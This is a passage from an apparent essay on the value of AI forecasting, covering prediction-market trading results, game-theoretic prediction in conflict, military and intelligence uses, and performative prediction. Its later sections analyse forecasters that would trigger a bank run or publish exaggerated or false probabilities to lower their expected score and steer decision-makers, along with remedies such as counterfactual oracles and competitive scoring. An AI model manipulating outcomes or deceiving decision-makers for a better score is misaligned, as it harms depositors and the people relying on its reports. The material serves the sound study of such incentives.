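| $10 on every forecast that showed an edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 only where the edge exceeded five points | 48 | −9.3% |
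| $10 after checks on liquidity, confidence and exposure | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same checks, with a quarter of Kelly's stake | 42 | +15.9% |

Stakes proportional to the edge did worst here, although Gu and colleagues recommend something very similar. The poor forecasts used here probably explain the difference. They had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 0.5 every time, so the forecasts that disagreed most with the market tended to be the most wrong.

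Kelly's formula can put a large share of capital on a poorly informed forecast. In one archived case from March 2026, the agent gave crude oil an 18 percent chance of reaching $100 by the end of the month, while the market gave it 65 percent. The agent's main evidence of the current price was a note on the market's page that conflict had pushed oil above $70. Traders had presumably seen more recent prices. The full formula would still have put 72.5 percent of the capital on a bet against oil reaching $100, and a quarter of that stake was 18 percent of the capital.

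The positive return in the table is weak evidence that the strategy works. Its 95 percent interval runs from 3.8 to 30 percent, but it is based on only 42 trades, some still unresolved. With earlier trades included and equal stakes on each, the return across 132 trades was 5.9 percent, with an interval from −4.5 to 16.1 percent.

### Live trading

Zhang and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent. For the last month they also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets instead of a fixed list. They lost about 1 percent on average there, but they traded much less, and one made no trades.

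This is the best evidence that a capable model with a search tool and a brokerage account does not automatically make money. It is weaker evidence about the strongest systems, because the models had little scaffolding and are now several generations old. They also chose their own stakes. The six models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi, and buying a contract at 50 cents and immediately selling it at 48 loses 4 percent.

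Gu and colleagues had more success when a fixed rule set the stakes. Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026 and turned $200 into $360.67, after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80 to 24 percent. The pilot shows that a forecasting edge can still be profitable after fees and unfilled orders, but its stakes were too small to run into most of the limits a large fund would face. The agent from *Beyond Forecasting* had made $53.92 over 20 live predictions.

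Stock markets can absorb much more money. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a model search the web and rate about 1,000 large American companies every trading day from April 2025. A portfolio of each day's 20 top-rated stocks would have gained about 50 percent by January 2026, while the index gained 26 percent. The model made its ratings before each day's trading, so they could not reflect later news. The excess return was statistically significant after adjustment for standard risk factors (t = 2.46), though nine months of a rising market is a short test. The model showed no skill at picking losers. Chen and Pu also cite earlier work that found profitable patterns in share prices shrink once researchers publish them.

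### The same accuracy for less money

A system can be worth a lot without being more accurate than experts. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to read 212 sources and answer Alexander's question about halving the rate of colds. He thinks a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

Suppose that either a $20,000 panel or an $8 forecast would raise a decision-maker from the public's accuracy on ForecastBench to that of the best AI. Under the cost-loss formula, that improvement is worth about 2 percent of the possible loss, so the panel pays for itself only when at least about $1 million is at stake, while the $8 forecast does so at about $400. Most decisions made by firms, charities and local governments have stakes between those two figures. The calculation assumes that the $8 forecast is as accurate as the panel, which nobody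 has tested for this product, and it leaves out the time needed to write a precise question.

Being able to make many forecasts matters even more to a trader. With the 5-point edge from the earlier example, a trader who can research 50 independent bets a year grows their capital by about 28 percent. An equally accurate trader who can research 500 grows it twelvefold, before costs. Alexander describes human traders who spend hours finding a mispriced market and can put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week for such errors.

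Forecasts from one system may share the same mistakes. If a firm uses a single model for 1,000 decisions, the forecasts are not independent, and a consistent bias would affect all of them.

### When everyone can buy the same forecast

A company that uses a flood forecast to protect its warehouse gains just as much if its neighbours have the same forecast, but a trader gains only from forecasts that market prices don't yet reflect. As good forecasts become easier to get, most of the benefit should therefore go to people who use them for decisions, while trading profits shrink. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) similarly argues that in finance generally, a real signal can earn little after trading costs and when many traders use it.

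Some traders will still make money, and much of it will come from casual bettors. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that in Kalshi's markets on the 2024 American elections, people who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 percent of the volume and had the best returns, while those who traded once had the worst. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) attributes ordinary users' losses to competition with professionals. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes how Kalshi also courts trading firms and hedge funds to act as market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell. A small company with a good forecasting bot has to compete with these firms as well as with other bots.

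Casual bettors are still putting money into prediction markets. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*, puts Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, nearly half of it in parlays, which pay only if several events all happen. Alexander expects bots to end up competing with one another for sports fans' money, and thinks ordinary people should stop betting.

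Prices should become more accurate, particularly in small markets. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices cannot contain all available information if research is expensive, because nobody could then recover the cost of doing it. FutureSearch's simulation gives a rough idea of how much error must remain to pay for research. If each of its 153 forecasts had cost $8, the total would have been $51 for each of the 24 positions. With about $2,000 in a position at a price near 50 cents, an average edge of 1.3 cents would cover that. A person whose time cost $300 a question would need an edge of 48 cents. Errors that were never worth a human's time should therefore mostly disappear, except those too small to cover spreads and fees.

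The same process reduces the reward for reading public information carefully, since hundreds of bots will have read it too. Private information, such as an unpublished poll, keeps its value, so people might become less willing to publish what they find, which would leave the bots with less to read. But cheap forecasters could also trade on questions that attract no traders today. Alexander hopes that markets will then cover far more questions and settle disagreements between rival AI systems.

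More bots do not help much if they all make the same mistakes. If N traders make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

Averaging the decisions of more models reduces the effect of their independent errors, but not of the errors they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each decision that the gap between price and value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. The correlation was higher among more capable models, though seven models are too few to establish a general rule.

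Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which models traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value when the models did more of the trading. The result reversed when every model read the same false commentary, according to which the value shown to them was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only models trading, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in the baseline. This was a severe test, because the commentary included instructions to trade on the lower figure and nothing contradicted it. The simulated market also had no well-informed people to profit by betting against the models.

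## Predicting an opponent in games, bargaining and war

In a conflict, the value of an accurate forecast depends on what the other side knows about it and how it can respond. If an army's commanders expect the enemy to predict an attack, they can attack somewhere else or choose the place at random. By contrast, a firm protecting its warehouse from a flood can only gain from a better forecast, because forecasting a flood does not change its course. In a conflict, accuracy can become worthless or even harm the forecaster, although in some cases it could prevent a war.

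### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin at the same moment. The predictor wins $1 if the coins show the same side and loses $1 if they differ. A predictor who guesses the opponent's choice correctly with chance a wins on average

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1

dollars a round, which is 20 cents at 60 percent accuracy and 80 cents at 90 percent.

The opponent can stop the predictor from profiting by tossing the coin instead of choosing a side. Each prediction then has a 50% chance of being right, and the predictor's average winnings fall to zero. The opponent doesn't need a forecasting system or any knowledge of how the predictor works. The predictor can therefore profit only from patterns in the opponent's choices. People who try to choose randomly tend to create such patterns by switching sides too often, but they can avoid this by using dice.

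When one option is better than the other, being unpredictable means sometimes taking the worse one. Suppose a convoy can take a short road or a long one, and the enemy can watch only one of them. The convoy loses 2 in extra time and fuel if it takes the long road, and 10 if it is ambushed. If the enemy picks a road at random, the convoy should always take the short one, for an average loss of 5. If the enemy can predict the convoy's habits, always taking the short road means losing 10 every trip, so the convoy does best to toss a coin, for an average loss of 6. The enemy still catches the convoy only half the time, but the average loss is 1 higher because the convoy now takes the long road on half its trips.

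Against a careful opponent, information about a decision already made can be worth far more than a forecast based on past behaviour. For example, choosing a convoy's route by coin toss does not help if the enemy then intercepts the orders.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or drive straight. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), first for the opponent and then for the predictor.

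| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Opponent drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the predictor always foresees the opponent's choice and makes the best reply. An opponent who knows this expects to get 2 by swerving, because the predictor will then drive straight, and 4 by driving straight, because the predictor will then swerve. So the opponent drives straight and the predictor swerves. The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983). It occurs in six of the 78 structurally distinct games in which two players each have two choices and rank the four outcomes without ties.

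The result assumes that the opponent knows about the predictor's ability, that the predictor always acts on its prediction, and that the predictor cannot commit to a move in advance. If the opponent does not know, it may well swerve out of caution, in which case the predictor can safely drive straight. A state with an excellent forecasting system could therefore have good reason to hide it.

The predictor can reverse this result by committing first. If it throws its steering wheel out of the window while the opponent is watching, it can no longer swerve, whatever it predicts. The opponent now gets 1 by driving straight and 2 by swerving, so it swerves, and the predictor gets 4. The commitment works only if the opponent sees it in time and has not made one of its own, because the drivers crash if both have thrown away their wheels.

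Real predictors make mistakes. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, analyse a predictor who is right with probability p. If we apply their method to Chicken and treat the ranks as payoffs, the predictor's opponent expects 2p + 3(1 − p) from swerving and 4p + (1 − p) from driving straight, so driving straight is better once p exceeds one half.

But a crash is usually much worse than losing face. If each driver's payoff from a crash is −100, the opponent should drive straight only when p exceeds 103/105, or about 98 percent. Below that level, accuracy helps the predictor. At 95 percent the opponent swerves and the predictor gets 3.95 on average. At 99 percent the opponent drives straight and the predictor gets 0.98. No published result suggests that anyone can predict a government's decisions in a crisis with 98 percent accuracy, so the paradox is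 a remote danger in a nuclear standoff. A leader who overestimates the other side's foresight could still refuse to back down, expecting the other side to predict this and yield.

In other games, the same foresight helps both sides. Many analysts model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as Chicken, with the Soviet Union choosing whether to withdraw its missiles and the United States choosing between a blockade and an air strike. In that model, a United States known to predict perfectly would have had to let the missiles stay. Brams and Kilgour change only the American ranking of the outcomes, so that the United States would rather not bomb missiles the Soviets are already removing, but would rather bomb them than let them stay.

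With those preferences, the Soviets expect 3p + 2(1 − p) from withdrawing and p + 4(1 − p) from keeping the missiles. Withdrawing is better when p exceeds one half. Accurate prediction then leads to the compromise that both sides rank second. Without prediction, this game has no stable pair of choices. Brams and Kilgour find eight such games among the 57 in which the players have no shared favourite outcome.

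They support their ranking with letters and memoirs from the crisis, but they also knew how it had ended. A government during a crisis would have to guess the other side's preferences, and it should reveal how well it can predict in one version but not in the other.

### Bargaining in the shadow of war

Wars destroy lives and property, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing at the start to the settlement they expect the fighting to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states sometimes fight anyway, partly because they disagree about who would win and have reasons not to tell each other what they know.

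Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, the winner of a war takes all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, so it expects 0.6 from war and rejects any smaller share. B thinks its own probability of winning is 0.6, so it expects 0.5 and rejects anything less. These minimum shares add up to 1.1, so no settlement satisfies both.

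If both sides accept a forecast that A has a 0.55 chance of winning, then A expects 0.45 from war and B expects 0.35. Any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 is at least as good for both as fighting. A settlement exists whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of that chance by no more than the total cost of war, here 0.2.

The states can avoid war without fully adopting the shared forecast. If each moves one third of the way towards 0.55, their estimates become 0.65 and 0.45, and a split of 0.55 to A is just acceptable to both. They can also avoid war if they both believe a wrong forecast, such as a 0.9 probability that A would win, though the terms would be unfair to B.

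A mediator with a trusted forecasting system could reduce the risk of war without telling either side what to do. The system would have to forecast who would win if war broke out, which is a conditional question, and models are still worse at those than at ordinary ones. There have also been too few wars to show that such a system deserves trust.

### Private forecasts, bluffing and future weakness

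A shared forecast works only if both sides believe it. If a state announces that its secret model gives it a 70 percent chance of winning, its rival has little reason to believe it, because the state would gain from saying so whatever the model had produced. Publishing the evidence could convince the rival, but if the state's confidence rests on a hole in the rival's air defences, revealing it would lose the advantage.

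A private forecast can make war more or less likely, because it changes how much a state is willing to risk. As Powell (2006) describes, a larger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the state that makes it.

Suppose B doesn't know whether A is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. A strong A accepts no less than 0.6, and a weak one no less than 0.3. If B offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when A is weak, but a strong A goes to war, which leaves B with 0.2 on average. The low offer is better for B whenever the chance that A is strong is below 60 percent.

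If B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A is strong, it makes the low offer and runs a 50 percent risk of war. If B also has a private forecast that identifies A's type correctly 80 percent of the time, it raises its offer when the forecast indicates a strong A. War then happens only when A is strong and the forecast is wrong, which is 10 percent of the time.

But if B starts out 70 percent sure that A is strong, it makes the high offer without a forecast, and there is no war. With the same forecasting system as before, B lowers its offer whenever the forecast indicates that A is weak, and the risk of war rises to 14 percent. A perfect forecast would bring it back to zero. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that giving one side a better forecasting system does not always make peace more likely.

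Fear of future weakness can cause a war even when both sides agree on every probability. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 0.1 a year for ten years, and A loses 0.1 by fighting whether or not it wins. A would win a war today with probability 0.55, but both states know that B is arming and that A's chance will fall to 0.3 within a year. War today is worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to A. If A waits, it can get at most 0.1 from the first year. It would then expect only 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.17 from fighting for the remaining 0.9, so B has no reason to offer more than that. A therefore attacks today, because waiting is worth at most 0.27.

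B would promise A half of the total to prevent this, but nothing would force B to keep the promise once it was stronger. Accurate shared forecasts make war more likely in this case, because A would not have attacked if it had not foreseen its decline. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to AI itself, arguing that a state that expects a rival to build superintelligence first may prefer to attack beforehand, and that this poses a significant risk of war.

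### What US intelligence did with better forecasts

Forecasts don't help a government that ignores them, and the US intelligence agencies largely ignored theirs. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, separate from the public tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it, trading with points instead of money.

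*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in ordinary intelligence reports. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so readers estimated the probabilities that the words implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the outcome than the readers' estimates.

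A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the conclusion and points out that analysts who write reports are under much more pressure to account for their judgments than participants in the market. The comparison is also less reliable if it used absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. The market was probably more accurate, but the margin is uncertain.

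Agencies made almost no use of the market. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it in total. The National Intelligence Council took over the project and then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent service was outside its research mandate. Funding ended in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's methods were even more accurate, and agencies circulated its training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

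In the 25 interviews, 60 percent of the officials attributed this partly to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' fear that the market would devalue their expertise. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 percent said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent mentioned difficulty of use or lack of transparency. Most interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so they may have judged the market more favorably than their colleagues would have.

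Language models can make forecasts cheaper and easier to get, but few of these officials thought cost or convenience was the obstacle. Models may help more with officials' lack of interest, because a minister who finds a probability useless on its own could ask a model to explain it and to describe the likely effects of each option. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, also attributes the earlier failures to internal politics. It proposes a simple process for officials to request forecasts, and a review of whether the forecasts influenced any decisions.

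### The RAND Forecasting Initiative

RAND, the American policy research institute, placed forecasters alongside its own analysts. It took over an existing public forecasting platform in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. According to RAND (2024), the programme's forecasts contributed to research on Russian propaganda before the German election and on whether China could build advanced chip-making machines. An unnamed US government client also commissioned forecasts on possible crises, from Syria to the South China Sea.

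In these documented cases, human forecasts served mostly as research material, and RAND does not identify a decision that changed as a result. In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting organisation on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since shut the platform down. According to the archive that RAND left online, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts, including those made under the platform's earlier owners, and 298 questions were scored.

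In one of the resulting comparisons, an expert workshop was slightly more accurate than the crowd in its forecasts about Chinese chip-making machines, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of a RAND report.

RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) still urges intelligence agencies to add forecasting to their existing methods. One of RAND's research centres also says it is developing "AI analysts" to do its research at machine speed, though this is still a plan.

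### Military and government use in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented military use of a language model in this period was for choosing targets. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined data from satellites, drones and intercepted communications, ranked targets and proposed ways to attack them. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Planning an attack involves some prediction of what the enemy will do, but Klare does not describe anyone using the system to put probabilities on future events.

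A second case concerns a false report about the present. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that in spring 2026 a claim circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the intelligence report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation (Mehta, 2026, *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

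Biddle's headline is overstated, because intercepting a ship does not necessarily lead to war. The incident still shows the danger of private beliefs in Fearon's model, since China could have corrected the mistake but did not know about it.

Other systems do something closer to forecasting but are further from being used. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia's front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a tool that uses data on past attacks and the weather to predict the type, area and time of Russian drone attacks. Its developers have tested it on real data and say it is ready to be connected to the army's systems. A second tool, which ranks artillery plans, is in trials.

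If the drone tool works, Russia can respond like a player in matching pennies, by making the times and places of its attacks less predictable. Bad weather and a limited choice of launch sites would make it hard to randomize them completely.

Two further cases are only announcements, and neither shows that a government has acted on a forecast. Lenta.ru's *НАТО спрогнозирует гибель руководителей стран* (2026) reports, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, that Dataminr's analysis of public data will become part of the Maven software NATO uses. Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026) covers Rift, a tool that the American firm Redpoint Advisors launched in late October to estimate the risk of conflict and protests in a country.

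Companies also point to successful forecasts that no government is known to have used. On 19 February 2026, VICO's *Notes on Iran* put the chance of an American strike on Iran by the end of March at 89 percent, compared with 63.5 percent on Polymarket. The strike came nine days later, giving VICO a Brier score of 0.012 and the market 0.133. A single success that a vendor chose to publicise is weak evidence of its general accuracy.

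*xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) describes a newspaper test in which Grok named the right day for the strikes, while three other chatbots picked dates between 3 and 8 March. When several systems guess dates in the same fortnight, one of them may easily be right by luck.

There is public evidence that armed forces use language models for targeting and for writing intelligence reports, but no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a government changed a decision because of a model's probability forecast. Classified use may be more extensive. The story of the Chinese ship became public only because people inside the system talked to journalists.

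### How long a lead could last

If a state's forecasts were clearly better than its rivals', the part of its lead that came from a better model would probably be the easiest to lose. On FABench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from China came within half a point of GPT-6 Astra from the United States. An unreleased model could be further ahead, but may not stay there for long. At the pace of improvement that Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025, getting a new model six months early lowers the Brier score by about 0.008, a fifth of the gap between the public and the best specialised AI on ForecastBench. Even at twice that pace, the reduction would be less than half of the gap.

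States also don't control most of the leading models. Klare reports that the US government barred Anthropic from serving the military after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and others have taken its place, so the military still has strong models, but a government that builds its forecasting around one company's system can lose access to that system over a contract dispute.

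More computing power would mainly let a state ask more questions. As with the AIA Forecaster, running the same model many more times on one question would add little accuracy. At FutureSearch's price of $8 a forecast, a million forecasts would cost $8 million, which most governments can afford. Computing power would give a more durable lead if it let a state train much better models than its rivals could, or simulate a conflict in useful detail.

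Secret data is harder to copy. On FABench, search raised GPT-6 Astra's score by over three times the gap between the first and fifth models, so access to search mattered more than the choice among leading models. Intercepted messages or satellite images could matter even more, though nobody has published a test of models with classified data. They can also reveal a decision the opponent has already made, even one made by coin toss. But using secret data can expose its source. If a state's forces always turn up where its enemy planned to attack, the enemy will change its codes.

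The most durable advantage may come from having an institution that acts on forecasts. The American agencies had a working prediction market for about ten years and barely used it, and a rival that bought a better model could easily make the same mistake. An agency would need to write questions that match real choices, decide in advance which probabilities would change its plans, and track how accurate the forecasts are. Officials have not settled how much to hand over to models. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* describes a 2026 conference session where a panellist named Kayyem wanted prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what follows. The Chinese ship incident supports her caution, because an institution that acts quickly on a model's output will do so even when the output is wrong.

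My guess is that a lead based only on a better model would last months, while one based on secret sources and good institutions could last years. But a rival can limit the damage without catching up, by randomising its choices, hiding its plans, or committing itself before the forecaster does. A very large lead would also be dangerous. If the leader expected to lose it soon, it would have a reason to use it quickly, and if its rivals expected it to grow, they would have the same motive as state A to attack early.

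## Forecasts that change the events they predict

An enemy who learns of a forecast can deliberately prove it wrong. Ordinary readers can change an outcome too, often without meaning to. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail can start the withdrawals that ruin it. A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of the event. It is self-consistent if it matches the event's probability after people have read it.

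### A forecaster that causes a bank run

Suppose a trusted AI system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published probability is above 0.50, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it fails with probability 0.10.

Both 0.95 and 0.10 are self-consistent, so an honest forecaster could publish either. But an accurate forecast p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for 0.95 and 0.09 for 0.10. A forecaster that only minimises its expected score will therefore publish 0.95 and probably cause the run.

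Skill normally can't lower the expected score p(1 − p), but this forecaster can lower it by making the event more predictable. It would cause a bank run only if doing so lowered its expected score. If a run led to failure with probability 0.85, the expected score for causing one would be 0.1275, and the forecaster would keep depositors calm instead.

A model's record can look accurate even when its forecasts cause the events they predict. If a model gave each of 100 banks a 95% chance of failing, and the forecasts themselves caused the failures, about 95 would fail, as forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to construct predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

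The argument assumes that enough depositors read and believe the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A chatbot's private answer to one depositor has almost none, but if thousands of depositors ask the same model, its answers have the effect of a published forecast.

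The argument also assumes that training or selection favours forecasts for the score they earn after publication, including any effect on depositors. Training on resolved questions does not do this directly, because the outcomes are already fixed. If a bank survived, a 0.95 forecast of failure scores badly even if publishing it would have caused a run. A model that developers keep retraining on new outcomes could still end up causing runs, but only by accident, depending on where its forecasts start. Forecasts that start at 0.30 settle at 0.10, because one bank in ten then fails, while forecasts that start at 0.60 settle at 0.95.

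*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the incentive could still influence a model's forecasts. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on past events might start doing this when it has information that people will read its answers. Competition could also select for such forecasts, without any model planning them, if customers keep buying from the vendor whose alarming forecasts come true.

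### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest

The bank's case is mild in one respect, because the forecaster at least reports the right probability. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give an example in which it does not. With numbers filled in, a coin lands heads with probability 0.70 if the published forecast is 0.50, and this probability rises by one point for every five points added to the forecast. For a forecast r, the true probability is

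q = 0.70 + 0.2(r − 0.50).

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.75. Retraining quickly brings a model close to it, from 0.70 to 0.74 and then 0.748. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when predictions have a small enough effect on outcomes and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

But a forecast of 0.833 has the best expected score. The coin then lands heads with probability 0.767, and the expected Brier score is 0.183, against 0.1875 for the honest forecast. Overstating the probability makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected Brier score by more than the forecast's error raises it.

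Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the normal case. Under broad assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is 0 or 1. For the Brier score, the size of the error follows from setting the slope of the expected score to zero:

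r − q = α(r − 0.5),

where α is the number of points by which the true probability moves for each point of the forecast. In the coin example this is 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067. The forecaster exaggerates towards whichever certainty is nearer, and exaggerates more when it has more influence. If α is 0.1, the error is at most five points.

Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as desired. The penalty for a given mistake then varies enormously with the probability, so a model trained on such a rule might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even the rules for yes-or-no questions might not save the bank, since they still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast.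 *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, but in a narrower model.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once people respond to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a Covid wave exceeds 50 percent. Distancing prevents the wave, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50 percent is therefore too high because it triggers distancing, and any forecast of 50 percent or less is too low because the wave then occurs.

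### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle. On a small random share of questions, an automatic process hides the forecast from everyone and scores it once the outcome is known. On all other questions, people read the forecast and the system gets no score. The system therefore can't raise its score by causing a bank run, because its forecast is scored only when depositors can't see it. Its best strategy is to report the probability of the event if nobody reads the forecast, which is 0.10 in the bank's case.

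A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 percent of the predicted figure, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the case where investors did not see its predictions, but its error persisted when they did.

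Warnings are more useful when they help prevent the events they predict. Health officials want to know how bad an epidemic will be if they do nothing, and they would be glad if that forecast turned out to be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also says that predictions of risks should be self-negating.

The design also wastes data, because only the hidden forecasts can be scored. If it hides 1 percent of forecasts, developers need 10,000 questions to obtain 100 scores. Users also have to go without an answer on the hidden questions. They can't ask a second copy of the system, because the first could predict that they would and forecast a world in which people had read the second copy's answer. In a market with many similar forecasters, hiding one forecaster's answer might change very little.

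### Conditional questions and competition

Another remedy, recommended by Boeken and colleagues, is to ask for the probability of the outcome under each possible response to the forecast. The bank fails with probability 0.95 if depositors run and 0.10 if they don't, and publishing those figures doesn't change them. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures for several pollution scenarios. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the question and no hidden cause affects both the response and the outcome. However, readers no longer learn whether the bank will fail, and the method relies on conditional forecasts, at which models are still weaker.

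Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest restricting a system to a short list of approved answers, which would prevent long manipulative messages. They warn against using this method for questions where giving an answer can itself make an unlikely event likely. Limiting the length of answers would not help the bank, because one number is enough to start a run.

Conditional forecasts also give advisers a new way to cheat. Hudson retells an example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions, the first with a 50 percent chance of success and the second with a 25 percent chance. If an adviser reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser claims that the first has only a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected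 score improves to 0.1875. The decision-maker never tries the first action, so nobody discovers the lie.

Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so that each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker toward a more predictable action, since that helps its rivals equally. Lying also lowers the liar's score. If a rival honestly reports 50 percent for the first action and the decision-maker believes the more optimistic forecast, the first action goes ahead, and the liar's expected Brier score is 0.34, worse than the rival's 0.25.

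Competition between forecasters works only if their forecasts are conditional. Suppose two forecasters compete on the unconditional question of whether a bank will fail, and a newspaper prints their average. If the first forecasts 0.10, the second can forecast 0.95, which raises the average to 0.525 and starts a run that makes failure 95% likely. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.77 and the second's is 0.0475 (lower is better), so competition has given the second a stronger incentive to ruin the bank.

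Hudson's proof also assumes that all the forecasters have the same information, and competition between them gives them only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. He proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition makes forecasters honest about the best action, so developers would have to build it in on purpose.

He tested the idea on small neural networks with eight possible actions. Networks trained without competition learned to influence the decision-maker's choice. Their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. However, the training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the decision. No published experiment appears to have tested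 whether language models acquire this incentive from their actual training.

### How people react to published probabilities

Forecasts of real events rarely have as much influence as the one in the bank example, but they do have some. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, told 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race. People who saw their preferred candidate projected to get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent. Those who saw the equivalent chance of winning, 87 percent, expected the candidate to get 64.6 percent of the vote, a landslide.

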